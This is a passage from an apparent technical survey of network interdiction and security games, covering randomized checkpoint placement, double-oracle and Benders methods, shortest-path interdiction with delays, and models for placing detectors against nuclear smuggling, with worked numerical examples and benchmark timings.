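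Suppose q is 0.8 on M→T, perhaps a well-lit bridge, and 0.2 on the other four edges of the small network. The capacities are then 1.25 on M→T and 5 on the others. The flow is 1.25 through M and 5 through N, so F = 6.25, and the minimum cut is {M→T, N→T}. The inspector spends 1.25/6.25 = 20% of the time on M→T and 80% on N→T, where inspection is less effective, and detects the evader with probability 0.16 on every route. If the inspector split the time equally between these two edges, the chance of detection would be 40% at M→T but only 10% at N→T, and the evader would go through N.

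The inspector should spread inspections across a cut, not along the evader's favourite route. If all the inspections are on E1→M and M→T, an evader who goes through N is never at risk. A cut is the most efficient way to put every route at risk. When an inspection always succeeds, every capacity is 1 and F is the number of edges in the smallest cut. With k checkpoints and a smallest cut of c edges, the police choose k of the c edges at random and stop the attacker with probability k/c.

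One maximum-flow computation is enough to find the best random blocking strategy, whereas finding the best fixed set of edges to remove is NP-hard. Washburn and Wood also extended the game to several inspectors or evaders and to unknown starting points and destinations.

*On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (2013) applies the same idea to supplies. In the earlier example of five roads leading to two bridges, if the shipper sees which edge the planner removes, at least 8 of the 10 tons can still get through. But if the shipper must load the convoys before learning which edge is gone, the planner can destroy one of the two bridges at random. On average, half of whatever the shipper sends is then lost, and at most 5 tons arrive.

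### Why moving first costs nothing

With fixed plans, the attacker's success rate in the small network is 0.63 when moving second and 0 when moving first. With random plans, the order doesn't matter. If the defender announces the probabilities 0.533 and 0.467, the attacker can't raise the success rate above 0.336. If the attacker announces 0.467 and 0.533, the defender can't push it below 0.336.

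This holds in every finite zero-sum game, by a theorem that John von Neumann published in 1928. The attacker's expected success is a weighted average over the possible pairs of plan and route, so it changes in proportion to either player's probabilities. Fulkerson and Harding's problem had the same property. The defender's best guarantee therefore equals the attacker's by the theory of linear programming, just as it equaled the opposing bound in their problem.

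A defender who commits first can therefore solve the game as if both sides moved at once, which is often easier. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) relies on this equivalence, which holds only if the two sides have exactly opposed interests and the random draw stays secret.

### Checkpoints in a city

*Urban Security* (Tsai, Yin and colleagues, 2010) introduced the Mumbai checkpoint game that Jain and colleagues later studied. The police place k checkpoints, and an attacker who reaches a target without meeting one gains that target's value.

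Washburn and Wood's cut does not solve the problem when targets differ in value, because the police should protect an important target more heavily than a minor one. The defender also has too many plans to list, and the attacker too many routes. Tsai and colleagues avoided listing them by computing only the probability that each road has a checkpoint. They estimated the chance of stopping the attacker by adding up these probabilities along the route. The sum is exact for one checkpoint but can be too high for two, because both may be on the same route.

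Jain and colleagues showed in 2011 how badly the approximate method can go wrong. In their example, three parallel roads lead from the start to a target worth 1, and a single road leads from there to a target worth 2. The police have two checkpoints. The approximate method covers each parallel road with probability 3/5 and the last road with probability 1/5, and it adds these to estimate that the police stop 4/5 of attacks on the more valuable target. But whenever one checkpoint is on the last road, the other is on a parallel road, and a third of the time the attacker's route passes both, so the estimate counts the same attack twice. The true chance of stopping the attack is 1/5 + 4/5 × 2/3 = 11/15, so the attacker's expected gain is 2 × 4/15 = 0.53. (The paper puts this at 0.8 or more, but its own general formula gives 0.53.) The best random plan limits the expected gain to 0.44.

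The error grows with the value of the far target. If that target is worth 100, the attacker can gain about 17 against the approximate plan. The police could have limited the attacker's gain to 2/3 by always guarding the last road and putting the other checkpoint on a random parallel road. In tests on a 45-node map of southern Mumbai, the approximate plan was wrong 90% of the time, and its average error was 215 when the average target was worth 500.

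### The double-oracle method

Jain and colleagues found exact answers with the double-oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum had introduced in 2003. It never lists all the plans or all the routes. It works like this:

1. Start with a short list of checkpoint plans and a short list of routes.
2. Solve the game in which both sides may use only the plans and routes on the lists. This is a small linear program, and it gives a probability for each plan and each route.
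3. Find the defender's best reply to the attacker's current probabilities, searching all plans and not just the listed ones. Add it to the list of plans.
4. Find the attacker's best reply to the defender's current probabilities, searching all routes. Add it to the list of routes.
5. Repeat from step 2 until neither reply improves on the current result.

When the method stops, neither side can gain by changing its probabilities, even by using choices that are not on its list. It must stop eventually, because in the worst case the lists grow to include every choice in the game.

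In the small network with one block, the method can start with the plan of blocking M→T and the route E1→M→T:

| Round | Plans listed | Routes listed | Attacker's success rate | Defender's best reply | Attacker's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M→T | E1→M→T | 0 | no improvement | E2→N→T |
| 2 | M→T | E1→M→T, E2→N→T | 0.63 | N→T | no improvement |
| 3 | M→T, N→T | E1→M→T, E2→N→T | 0.336 | no improvement | no improvement |

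It finishes without ever listing E1→N→T or the other three blocks.

In a city, steps 3 and 4 are the hard ones. The defender's best reply is to choose the k roads that together intercept as much of the attacker's traffic as possible, which Jain and colleagues proved is NP-hard. With a single inspector, the attacker's best reply is an ordinary shortest-path problem in which each road's length is the chance of meeting a checkpoint there. But when a plan contains several checkpoints, driving past two from the same plan is no worse for the attacker than driving past one, so a road's danger depends on the rest of the route, and finding the best reply is NP-hard as well. Jain and colleagues used integer programs for both.

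Each best reply also gives a bound on the value of the game, which shows how far the current answer is from the optimum. On a densely connected 50-node network with two checkpoints, the method took 310 rounds to reach the exact answer, but after 210 rounds the bounds were within 1% of the largest target value.

The largest map in the 2011 tests covered southern Mumbai and had 252 intersections. It has at least 10¹² routes, and there are roughly 10¹⁰ ways to place four checkpoints on it. Solving the problem took 17 seconds with one checkpoint and nine and a half hours with four.

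Two years later, Jain and colleagues cut those nine and a half hours to 31 seconds. Their new algorithm tries a quick reply before searching for a best one. For the defender, it picks the road that intercepts the most valuable traffic, removes the intercepted routes, and repeats until the checkpoints run out. This method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction in the attacker's expected gain. For the attacker, the algorithm runs a version of Dijkstra's method that keeps track of which of the defender's plans already intercept the route. It searches for a best reply only when the quick one brings no improvement, which happened in about 2% of the rounds for the defender and 16% for the attacker.

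The better starting lists came from Washburn and Wood's result. The algorithm treats the most valuable target as the only one, draws several checkpoint plans from the minimum cut around it, and adds the attacker's shortest open route against each plan. On random 50-node networks, this reduced the average running time from 330 seconds to 77, even without the quick replies. Starting from random plans increased it to 435 seconds.

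Jain and colleagues could now solve the game for the whole of Mumbai. With eight targets, solving it took 27 seconds for one checkpoint, about two hours for five, and about two minutes for ten. They had expected intermediate numbers of checkpoints to be the hardest, as in other security games.

### Random delays

Checkpoints in these games stop the attacker. *The Shortest Path Interdiction Problem with Randomized Interdiction Strategies* (Holzmann and Smith, 2021) studies blocks that only lengthen a road, and the defender may put several on the same road. The defender announces a probability distribution for each block, and the attacker takes the route with the shortest expected length.

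Holzmann's 2019 dissertation, *Network Interdiction under Uncertainty*, gives an example in which the defender has two blocks. A direct road to the target has length 3.9, which rises to 4.8 with one block and 11.1 with two. Two other routes have lengths 4.5 and 5.7. If the defender puts both blocks on the direct road, the attacker takes the route of length 4.5. The best fixed plan puts one block on the direct road and one on the 4.5 route, and the attacker still takes the direct road, at length 4.8. The best random plan that Holzmann shows puts each block on the direct road with probability one half. Both land there a quarter of the time, so the direct road has an expected length of 6.15. The remaining probability is spread thinly over the other roads, and the attacker's best route has an expected length of 5.43.

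The difficulty of the defender's problem depends on how much delay each further block on a road adds. If every block adds the same delay, the problem is a linear program, as it was for Fulkerson and Harding. If each block adds more delay than the last, or each adds less, the problem is NP-hard.

The two hard cases call for opposite plans. When each extra block on a road adds more delay than the last, the defender wants blocks to land on the same road now and then, and the best plan gives every block the same probability of landing on a given road. The hard part is deciding how much of the budget each road should get. When each extra block adds less delay than the last, stacking is wasteful, so each road should get its share from as few different blocks as possible. Solving a linear program gives candidate shares, and the hard part is packing them into blocks. Holzmann gives a fast method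 for this second case that always achieves more than 63% of the improvement the best random plan makes over no blocking.

For growing delays and other general cases, Holzmann used a nonlinear solver that doesn't guarantee the best plan. With four blocks, it took an average of about a second on 10-node networks and 18 minutes on 50-node networks. It hadn't finished three of the fifteen 80-node networks after two hours.

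When the blocking plan is fixed, an attacker can maximise the chance of getting through by setting each road's length to −ln of its success rate and taking the shortest route. This can fail when the plan is drawn at random and the attacker can't see the draw. Suppose a block lowers a road's success rate from 0.8 to 0.2 and is present half the time. The attacker gets through with probability 0.5, but the average of −ln 0.8 and −ln 0.2 is 0.916, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.4. An attacker who minimises expected length will therefore rate uncertain roads as worse than they are, and may choose a different route from one who maximises the chance of getting through. Holzmann and Smith's results concern travellers who care about expected length, such as time or fuel.

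### The traveller's side

The traveller in the small network also needed a random plan to be sure of 0.336. In *Contested Route Planning* (2025), Černý, Iyengar and Kroer worked with the US Office of Naval Research to compute such plans for military supply vehicles. A planner picks the vehicle's route while an opponent with a limited budget picks roads and bridges to attack, and neither sees the other's choice. The planner minimises travel time plus a penalty for every attack the vehicle meets.

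Penalties add up along a route, so the vehicle's best reply is an ordinary shortest path, with each road's expected penalty included in its length. This avoids the double counting that made the attacker's reply hard to compute in Mumbai. The opponent's best reply is a knapsack problem, with expected penalties in place of delays, and standard methods solve it quickly at these sizes. The double-oracle method took under a minute and a half on a map of southern California with 56,410 nodes and 158,676 edges, at every budget tested.

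To judge the plans, Černý and colleagues assumed that a vehicle survives an attack on a bridge with probability 0.5 and an attack on an ordinary road with probability 0.8. The fastest route across that map has 34 bridges or similar structures among its 370 edges. An opponent who knows the route and has a budget of 6 can attack six of them, so the vehicle gets through with probability 0.5⁶, or 1.56%. No other fixed route does better. With the random plan, the vehicle gets through 29% of the time. On a map of the Ukrainian front line near Toretsk, the vehicle gets through 8% of the time on the fastest route, 20% on a fixed route chosen to avoid attacks, and 71% with the random plan.

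The plan minimises expected penalties rather than maximising the chance of survival. The penalty is 3 for a bridge and 1 for an ordinary road, which is close to the ratio of −ln 0.5 to −ln 0.8. But averaging these penalties over a hidden draw has the same flaw as averaging lengths.

A random plan also depends on a good estimate of the opponent's budget. On a smaller Californian map, a vehicle facing an opponent with a budget of 6 got through 38% of the time when it had planned for a budget of 1, compared with 70% when it had planned for 6.

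## 2002: exact plans built from the attacker's replies

The 1995 hardness result means that probably no method is fast on every network. But in 2002, Israeli and Wood gave several algorithms that find the best plan for a particular network and prove that no other plan is better. In each round, the defender proposes a plan, a shortest-path calculation finds the attacker's reply, and that reply restricts the defender's next proposal.

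### Turning two problems into one

The model covers blocks that slow an edge as well as blocks that destroy it. Edge e has length c(e). Blocking it uses w(e) of the budget b and adds a delay g(e). Let x(e) be 1 if the defender blocks e and 0 if not, and let y(e) be 1 if the attacker's route uses e and 0 if not. The defender's problem is then

max over x of [ min over y of the sum of (c(e) + g(e)·x(e))·y(e) ],

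where the blocked edges must fit the budget and y must describe a route from the start S to the target T.

The inner minimum is a linear program that sends one unit of flow from S to T, with as much flowing out of every node in between as flows in. Splitting the unit among several routes doesn't help the attacker, because the result is an average of their lengths, which is never below the shortest.

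Optimisation software can't directly handle a maximum wrapped around a minimum. But every linear program that minimises has a counterpart that maximises and reaches the same value, called its dual. In the dual of the shortest-path problem, every node v gets a number d(v), and the aim is to make d(T) as large as possible without letting the numbers rise along any edge by more than the edge's length. If we put the dual in place of the attacker's minimum, the two maximisations merge into one:

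maximise d(T)

subject to

- d(S) = 0,
- d(v) − d(u) ≤ c(e) + g(e)·x(e) for every edge e from u to v,
- the sum of w(e)·x(e) over all edges ≤ b,
- x(e) is 0 or 1 for every edge.

This is Fulkerson and Harding's program, except that each edge now gets its full delay or none. That makes it a mixed-integer program, meaning that only some of its unknowns must be whole numbers.

The number d(v) is a lower bound on the distance the attacker must travel to reach v. At T, as in Fulkerson and Harding's problem, it equals the length of the attacker's best route. At other nodes it may be less than the true distance, because raising it would not increase d(T). In the small network with M→T blocked, d(N) has to be 0.105 for d(T) to reach 0.462, but d(M) could be 0.105 or 0 without changing the answer.

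The merger works because a delay changes the lengths of the attacker's routes but not which routes exist. If the program banned blocked edges outright, the dual would multiply x(e) by another unknown and would no longer be linear, so solvers often represent a destroyed edge by a very long delay.

To solve a mixed-integer program, a solver first lets x(e) take fractional values between 0 and 1. The optimum of this relaxation is an upper bound on what any real plan can achieve. The solver then picks an edge, splits the plans into those that block it and those that don't, and computes a bound for each group. It discards any group whose bound is no better than the best plan found so far. The search is fast if the bounds are close to what real plans can achieve, and very slow if they are far above it.

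With moderate delays the program works well as it stands. Yeh (2026), in *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction*, used it to check plans that Yeh and colleagues had found earlier with a search heuristic. In that model, guarding a node or damaging an edge lengthens the attacker's path in proportion to its original length. On eighteen grids with three or five rows, a free solver found plans that provably make the attacker's route as long as possible, in seventeen cases within ten seconds. The heuristic's plans gave routes that were 3.55% shorter on average. On eighteen larger grids, up to 15 by 30, the program produced good plans but could not prove them optimal in the time allowed.

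### Destroyed edges as long delays

If a model represents a destroyed edge as a delay, too short a delay can lead to a poor plan. Israeli and Wood give an example in which any delay between 5 and 10 leads to a plan with a shortest path of length 12, although the best plan reaches 20. A network with three separate routes from S to T, of lengths 2, 12 and 20, gives the same numbers. Each route has two equal edges. If the defender can destroy two edges, the best plan is to cut the routes of length 2 and 12, which leaves the attacker the route of length 20.

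Now replace destruction by a delay g. If the defender puts one block on each of the two shorter routes, the shortest one has length 2 + g. If both blocks go on the shortest route, it has length 2 + 2g, and the attacker switches to the route of length 12 once that is shorter. The program compares these computed lengths:

| Delay g | Both blocks on the shortest route | One block on each of the two shorter routes | Plan chosen | True length after destruction |
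|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 6 | both on the shortest | 12 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | both on the shortest | 12 |
| 15 | 12 | 17 | one on each | 20 |
| 18 or more | 12 | 20 | one on each | 20 |

Errors are hardest to detect with delays between 5 and 10. With a delay of 4, the program reports a length of 10, but deleting the two edges and rerunning Dijkstra's algorithm gives the true length of 12, which reveals the error. With a delay of 8, the program reports 12 and the same check confirms it, even though the plan is wrong.

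The obvious remedy is a huge delay. Israeli and Wood suggest the number of nodes times the greatest edge length, which no route without repeated nodes can exceed. Here that is 5 × 10 = 50. This delay gives the right plan but makes the relaxation's bound loose. With fractional blocks, the defender can divide 2 × 50 = 100 units of delay among the three routes and raise each to (2 + 12 + 20 + 100)/3 = 44.7. The solver therefore starts from a bound of 44.7, although no plan with whole blocks gets beyond 20. In large networks, closing that gap takes most of the running time.

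### Why a better plan must touch the attacker's route

Israeli and Wood's other algorithms rely on the fact that any plan better than the defender's current plan B must block at least one edge that B leaves open on the attacker's best route against B. Call that route P and its length L. If a new plan blocks no edges of P beyond those B already blocks, P's length is still at most L, so the new plan is no better than B.

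When a block destroys an edge, the attacker's route P contains no blocked edges, so any better plan must block at least one edge of P. In the small network with M→T blocked, the attacker takes E2→N→T, so any plan that holds the attacker below 0.63 must block E2→N or N→T.

The only property of lengths the argument uses is that a route's length depends on its own edges alone, so it also holds for success rates. Some later algorithms for Windows networks use the same fact to branch on the edges of a single shortest path.

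### The covering algorithm

Each reply by the attacker thus gives the defender a requirement: block at least one edge of this route. The requirements stay in force as the search goes on. A plan that misses one of them leaves the attacker a route that is no longer than the best length already achieved. For destroyed edges, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with no blocks and no requirements.
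2. Find the attacker's best route against the current plan. If it is longer than any result so far, record the plan as the best one. If no route is left, the plan is a cut, and the search is over.
3. Add the requirement that the defender block at least one edge of that route.
4. Look for any plan within the budget that meets all the requirements. If there is one, make it the current plan and go back to step 2. If there is none, stop, because the recorded plan is optimal.

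The current plan never meets the newest requirement, so the algorithm never tries the same plan twice and must eventually stop.

With one block allowed in the small network, the algorithm needs only two of the attacker's replies. If nothing is blocked, the attacker takes E1→M→T, so the defender must block E1→M or M→T to lower the attacker's success rate. Suppose the algorithm picks M→T. The attacker then takes E2→N→T, with success rate 0.63. To get below 0.63, the defender must also block E2→N or N→T. No single edge is on both routes, so blocking M→T is optimal. The algorithm proves this without evaluating the third route or trying the other four edges.

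With two blocks, it takes a little longer, especially if the search starts with a poor choice:

| Plan tried | Attacker's reply | Success rate | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | E1→M→T | 0.72 | E1→M or M→T |
| E1→M, M→T | E2→N→T | 0.63 | E2→N or N→T |
| M→T, E2→N | E1→N→T | 0.56 | E1→N or N→T |
| M→T, N→T | none | 0 | |

After the third reply, only N→T can meet the last two requirements with one block. The defender has to combine it with E1→M or M→T, and both combinations are cuts.

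Step 4 is a set-covering problem, which means choosing a few edges so that every listed route contains at least one of them. Set covering is NP-hard, but this version has no lengths or delays, so nobody has to choose a delay length to represent destruction. Israeli and Wood also use a greedy heuristic at this step, which can often find a plan quickly, but only an exact search can show that no plan exists.

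The list of routes could in principle become enormous. Yeh notes that if two shortest routes meet at a node, the attacker can follow one up to that node and the other from there, and the combined route is also a shortest route. For example, a journey of ten stages with two equally long roads at each stage has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 shortest routes, and a defender with two blocks can lengthen the journey only by closing both roads of the same stage.

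The proof needs requirements for only some of the routes. With three stages there are eight shortest routes, and four of them are enough: upper–upper–upper, upper–lower–lower, lower–upper–lower and lower–lower–upper. If the defender closes any two roads on different stages, one of these four avoids both. With ten stages, six well-chosen routes out of the 1,024 are enough. The algorithm uses whichever route the shortest-path calculation returns, so it may need more than six.

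### Benders decomposition and "supervalid" inequalities

Benders decomposition, named after Jacques Benders, who proposed it in 1962, splits a program into a master problem with the whole-number decisions and a subproblem with the rest. Here the subproblem is the attacker's shortest path. The master problem contains a list of routes found so far, and asks for the plan that makes the shortest route on the list as long as possible:

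maximise z

subject to

- z ≤ the sum of c(e) + g(e)·x(e) over the edges of P, for every listed route P,
- the budget constraint, with x(e) equal to 0 or 1.

The attacker may have a better route that is not on the list, so z is an upper bound on what the defender can achieve. A shortest-path calculation finds the attacker's best route against the plan. The plan guarantees that the attacker must travel at least that far, and the algorithm adds the route to the list. It stops when z equals the greatest distance guaranteed by any plan so far.

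On the network with routes of length 2, 12 and 20, two blocks and a delay of 50, the method might go like this. With only the shortest route listed, the master problem puts both blocks on it and gives a bound of 102. The attacker replies with the route of length 12. With both routes listed, the best plan puts one block on each, for a bound of 52, and the attacker replies with the route of length 20. With all three listed, two blocks can't cover every route, so the bound drops to 20, which matches the attacker's last reply, and the search ends. The earlier bounds of 102 and 52 are high only because of the artificial delay. With thousands of routes, the master problem can keep producing poor plans for a long time because each looks as if it might be worth 52.

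Israeli and Wood therefore add extra constraints, which they call supervalid inequalities, to the master problem. An ordinary valid inequality in integer programming removes fractional solutions and keeps every feasible plan. A supervalid inequality may also remove feasible plans, even optimal ones, but it must leave at least one optimal plan unless the best plan found so far is already optimal.

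The simplest supervalid inequality requires the defender to block at least one edge of the attacker's current route. It rules out the current plan and many others, but no plan better than the best one found so far. If no plan satisfies all the inequalities, no better plan exists, and the algorithm can stop even if the upper bound is still above the best plan's value.

With finite delays, some routes need more than one block. Suppose the best result so far is 18, and a route of length 10 has no edge with a delay above 3. Two blocks would lengthen it to at most 16, so any better plan must place at least three blocks on it. Requiring three blocks excludes far more plans than requiring one, and if the budget allows only two, no plan can beat 18.

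Supervalid inequalities can discard plans that tie with the best one found, so they don't suit a defender who wants every optimal plan. *Extracting Alternative Solutions from Benders Decomposition* (2025) uses Israeli and Wood's problem to show how to recover these plans, and also looks for other routes that are as short, or nearly as short, as the traveller's best. The near-ties matter most when the lengths are estimates, since a route that looks slightly too long may be the shortest.

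### Two vital edges that no cut contains

For flows, Ratliff, Sicilia and Lubore had shown that the best edges to remove always lie together in one cut. The exact method in *The k most vital arcs in the shortest path problem* was wrong, and Bar-Noy and colleagues corrected it in 1995. Israeli and Wood show that the cut result does not carry over to shortest paths, with a counterexample in which no single cut contains both of the two most vital edges. Searching cut by cut can therefore miss the best edges to remove.

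A journey in two legs, from S to a junction A and from A to T, shows how this can happen. Each leg has one fast road of length 1 and two slow roads of length 5, so the shortest path has length 2. The defender can close two roads. Closing both fast roads forces the attacker to take a slow road on each leg, which raises the shortest path to 10. Any other pair leaves at least one fast road open, so the shortest path is at most 6.

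To cut S off from T, the defender would have to close all three roads of the first leg or all three of the second. The two fast roads are on different legs, so any cut that contains both includes a road it doesn't need. A defender who considered only cuts without unneeded roads would therefore close two roads on the same leg and reach a length of only 6. Greedy blocking finds the right answer, because closing one fast road raises the length to 6 and closing the other then raises it to 10. The covering algorithm also finds it, because its requirements come from routes, and every route uses one road from each leg.

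### Running times

Israeli and Wood found their decomposition algorithms orders of magnitude faster than solving the mixed-integer program directly. Supervalid inequalities also sped up the direct approach. For problems where interdiction destroys edges, they recommended the covering algorithm.

Croella and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with a modern solver on networks of the same design. Each network is a square grid with a start joined to every node in the first column and a target joined to every node in the last. Edge lengths are random whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the defender may destroy 5 or 10 edges. Each time below is the average over five networks, in seconds. The mixed-integer program used much better delays than the uniform ones of 2002.

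| Grid | Edges destroyed | Covering algorithm | Mixed-integer program | Program with supervalid inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 7 × 7 | 10 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| 9 × 9 | 10 | 1.4 | 40.7 | 17.5 |
| 12 × 12 | 5 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| 12 × 12 | 10 | 6.8 | 373.1 | 62.2 |

The covering algorithm was the fastest in every group, and its lead grew with the budget. Doubling the budget on the largest grids raised its time from 4.2 to 6.8 seconds, while the plain program's time rose more than fiftyfold.

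The reason is how tight the bounds are. A plan achieves a length of at least z exactly when it blocks an edge of every route shorter than z. This is a pure covering condition, and for every grid size and budget tested, the bounds from its relaxation were on average at most 3.86% too high. With ten edges destroyed, the bounds from the mixed-integer program were 22% to 33% too high, even when Croella and colleagues calculated the delays from the known optimum.

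They also tried a uniform delay of 10, the length of the longest edge in these grids. On one network this produced a plan that was not optimal, so the error in the three-route example also occurs in practice.

### Smaller penalties for many pairs

The covering algorithm loses its advantage when the defender cares about several journeys at once. Croella and colleagues study a defender who maximises the sum of the shortest distances over a list of start–end pairs. Lengthening any one journey can improve the sum, so after each reply the algorithm can require only that the defender block an edge on at least one of the attacker's routes.

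In the small network, suppose the defender cares about the average over both entry nodes. If the defender blocks nothing, the attacker takes E1→M→T from one and E2→N→T from the other, so a better plan must block at least one of those four edges. This rules out only E1→N as a single block. With more pairs, the routes together cover most of the network, so the requirement rules out very little. On 124 networks where every pair of nodes counted, the covering algorithm found the optimum and proved it within half an hour for only 13.

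The mixed-integer program still works for many pairs, with a separate set of node numbers for each starting point, but it needs delays to represent destroyed edges. Croella and colleagues call them penalties and work out how small they can be. For one pair, S and T, and an edge e from u to v, the smallest safe penalty is the largest value of

D(S, T) − [ D(S, u) + c(e) + D(v, T) ]

over all plans within the budget that destroy e, or zero if that is negative. D is the distance after the plan. The bracket is the length of a trip that goes through e and otherwise uses only surviving edges, and the penalty makes up the amount by which such a trip would undercut the true shortest path.

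In the three-route network with two blocks, each edge of the route of length 2 needs a penalty of 18. If the defender destroys one of these edges and one on the route of length 12, the true distance is 20, but without a penalty a trip through the destroyed edge on the shortest route would be only 2 long. By the same reasoning, the edges of the route of length 12 need a penalty of 8. The edges of the longest route need none, because a shorter route is always open when one of them is destroyed. With these penalties the relaxation gives exactly 20, compared with 44.7 under the uniform penalty of 50.

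The formula refers to every plan within the budget because destroyed edges interact. In a five-node example from Croella and colleagues, the distance between two nodes is 6. Destroying one edge leaves it at 6 and destroying another raises it to 8, but destroying both raises it to 13, so a penalty based on the detour around a single missing edge would be too small.

Trying all the plans would amount to solving the original problem, so Croella and colleagues use an upper limit that can be computed quickly. If the defender can destroy at most b edges, their method finds b + 1 routes that share no edge the defender could destroy. At least one of these routes survives any plan, so the distance can never exceed the length of the longest one. A minimum-cost flow calculation finds the set of such routes with the smallest total length. In the three-route network, the set includes all three routes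 and the limit is 20. Subtracting the length of the shortest trip through each edge from 20 gives penalties of 18, 8 and 0, the smallest safe values.

Croella and colleagues tested 229 networks with 16 to 100 nodes, counting all pairs and allowing half an hour for each network. The program solved 52 of them with the uniform penalty, 171 with penalties based on surviving routes, and 190 when those penalties were also adjusted to each starting point. More than half of the adjusted penalties were zero. On the networks where every version of the relaxation finished, the average gap between the bound and the best known plan fell from 102.5% to 4.6%. Computing the best penalties took at most 4.2 seconds. Large networks remained difficult, and the program solved 35 of the 55 with at least 80 nodes.

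Supervalid inequalities did not make up for poor penalties. On the same 124 networks that Croella and colleagues used to test the covering algorithm, the program solved 116 with the best penalties alone and 96 when they added supervalid inequalities during the search. Each new inequality ruled out the plan that had just produced it, so the solver had no accepted plan to compare its bounds with and kept searching among plans that could not be optimal. Restricting the search to plans better than the best one found raised the number solved to 113.

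## 2003 to 2013: the attacker's chance of success as the objective

In Croella and colleagues' model, the defender adds up the lengths of many journeys. A government trying to stop nuclear smuggling must also consider many possible journeys, but it cares about the chance that the material gets through rather than the distance it travels. From 2003 on, researchers built models that minimise this chance directly.

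The demand for these models came from border agencies. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Improving detection of nuclear smuggling goal of computer model of mechanical engineers* (2007), the United Nations had received reports of nearly 300 nuclear smuggling attempts from Russia and other former Soviet countries since 1995. Los Alamos National Laboratory had spent four years using a model by David Morton and Feng Pan to advise on where in Russia to put radiation detectors. Pan's dissertation, *Stochastic network interdiction*, came out of the same effort, a joint programme of the US Department of Energy and Russian customs.

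### Detectors and an unknown smuggler

Pan, Charlton and Morton (2003) set out the model in *Interdicting Smuggled Nuclear Material*, and proved that the problem is NP-hard. The game goes like this:

1. The defender installs detectors on some edges, within a budget. A detector on edge e lowers the chance of crossing it unnoticed from p(e) to p′(e).
2. Chance picks the smuggler's start and destination. The defender knows only the probability of each pair.
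3. The smuggler, who knows where the detectors are, takes the route with the best chance of getting through.

The defender minimises the expected value of that best chance. In the small network, suppose the smuggler is equally likely to start at E1 or E2 and a detector never misses. With no detectors, the expected chance is (0.72 + 0.63)/2 = 0.675. A detector on M→T makes a smuggler starting at E1 go through N, which lowers the expected chance only to (0.56 + 0.63)/2 = 0.595. A detector on N→T stops any smuggler starting at E2 and lowers the expected chance to 0.36, and no other single detector does better.

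To write this as a program, call each pair of start and destination a scenario, and let Prob(k) be the probability of scenario k. The number π_k(v) stands for the smuggler's best chance of getting from node v to the destination of scenario k. As before, x(e) is 1 if the defender puts a detector on e and 0 if not. Towle and Luedtke (2017), in *New Solution Approaches for the Maximum-Reliability Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem*, give the program that Pan and Morton published in 2008:

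minimise the sum over all scenarios k of Prob(k)·π_k(start of k)

subject to

- π_k(destination of k) = 1,
- π_k(u) ≥ p(e)·π_k(v) − (p(e) − p′(e))·U_k(v)·x(e) for every edge e from u to v,
- π_k(u) ≥ p′(e)·π_k(v) for every edge e that can take a detector,
- the budget constraint, with x(e) equal to 0 or 1.

U_k(v) is the smuggler's best chance of success from v when there are no detectors, which the defender can compute beforehand. If e has no detector, the second constraint becomes π_k(u) ≥ p(e)·π_k(v). If e has one, the second constraint's lower bound on π_k(u) is at most p′(e)·π_k(v), because π_k(v) cannot exceed U_k(v), so the third constraint is at least as strict.

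The program would still be correct with 1 in place of U_k(v), but the relaxation would be much weaker. For example, the edge E1→N has a success rate of 0.8 and a perfect detector, and the best chance from N is 0.7. Half a detector lowers the chance through this edge from 0.56 to 0.28 with U = 0.7, but to 0.16 with U = 1. With U = 1, seven tenths of a detector is enough to close the edge. A solver that starts from these optimistic bounds has to search longer, as it does with oversized penalties on destroyed edges.

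Each scenario adds its own set of values for all the nodes, so the program grows quickly. In *Minimizing a Stochastic Maximum-Reliability Path* (2008), Pan and Morton therefore split it up as in Benders decomposition. Once the detectors are in place, each scenario is a separate best-route calculation, and its result adds a constraint on the detector plan to the master problem. Towle and Luedtke tested a later Benders method by Bodur and colleagues to the same 1% tolerance and found it three to four times faster than Pan and Morton's, though part of the gain came from newer hardware.

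Towle and Luedtke's own improvement was simpler. The best chance of getting from a node to a given destination does not depend on where the smuggler started, so scenarios with the same destination can share one set of these probabilities. Solving this smaller program directly beat the best existing Benders method. If there is only one target, as in the basic game, a random entry node changes only the objective. Solver designers still use the smuggling problem as a test case, as in *Disjunctive Benders Decomposition* (2025).

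### Detectors at border crossings

The problem shrinks if detectors can go only at the border crossings of one country, since the smuggler then meets at most one of them. In the reduction Nehme describes, the smuggler's success rate at each crossing in each scenario is the product of the best chance of reaching the crossing, the chance of passing it, and the best chance of getting from there to the destination. Each scenario then becomes a list of crossings and their success rates, and the rest of the map is no longer needed. Nehme's American example has 136 road crossings from Canada and Mexico.

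Against a single known smuggler, this version is trivial when detectors never miss, because the defender can cover the crossings with the highest success rates until the budget runs out. Uncertainty about the smuggler makes it NP-hard. Any railway map can be turned into a case of this problem, with each town as a border crossing and each line as a scenario in which the smuggler can use the crossings at either end equally well. The defender stops a scenario only by covering both crossings. With k detectors, the defender can stop k(k − 1)/2 scenarios if and only if the map has k towns that are all directly joined to each other, and finding such a group is a standard NP-hard problem.

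Greedy blocking can fail with as few as three crossings. Suppose the smuggler can use only crossing A with probability 0.4, and either B or C with probability 0.6. Detectors never miss, and an unwatched crossing is always safe for the smuggler.

| Detectors | Best plan | Chance that the smuggler gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 |
| 1 | A | 0.6 |
| 2 | B and C | 0.4 |
| 3 | A, B and C | 0 |

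The best plan for two detectors drops A. Nehme found that for some budgets the best plan is easy to compute, and that each of these easy plans contains the one before. In this example they are the plans for zero, one and three detectors. The defender can find them by paying a price per detector instead of obeying a budget, as in Derbes's method for flows. No price leads to the plan for two detectors, because going from one detector to three lowers the smuggler's chance of success by 0.3 per added detector, while adding just one lowers it by 0.2.

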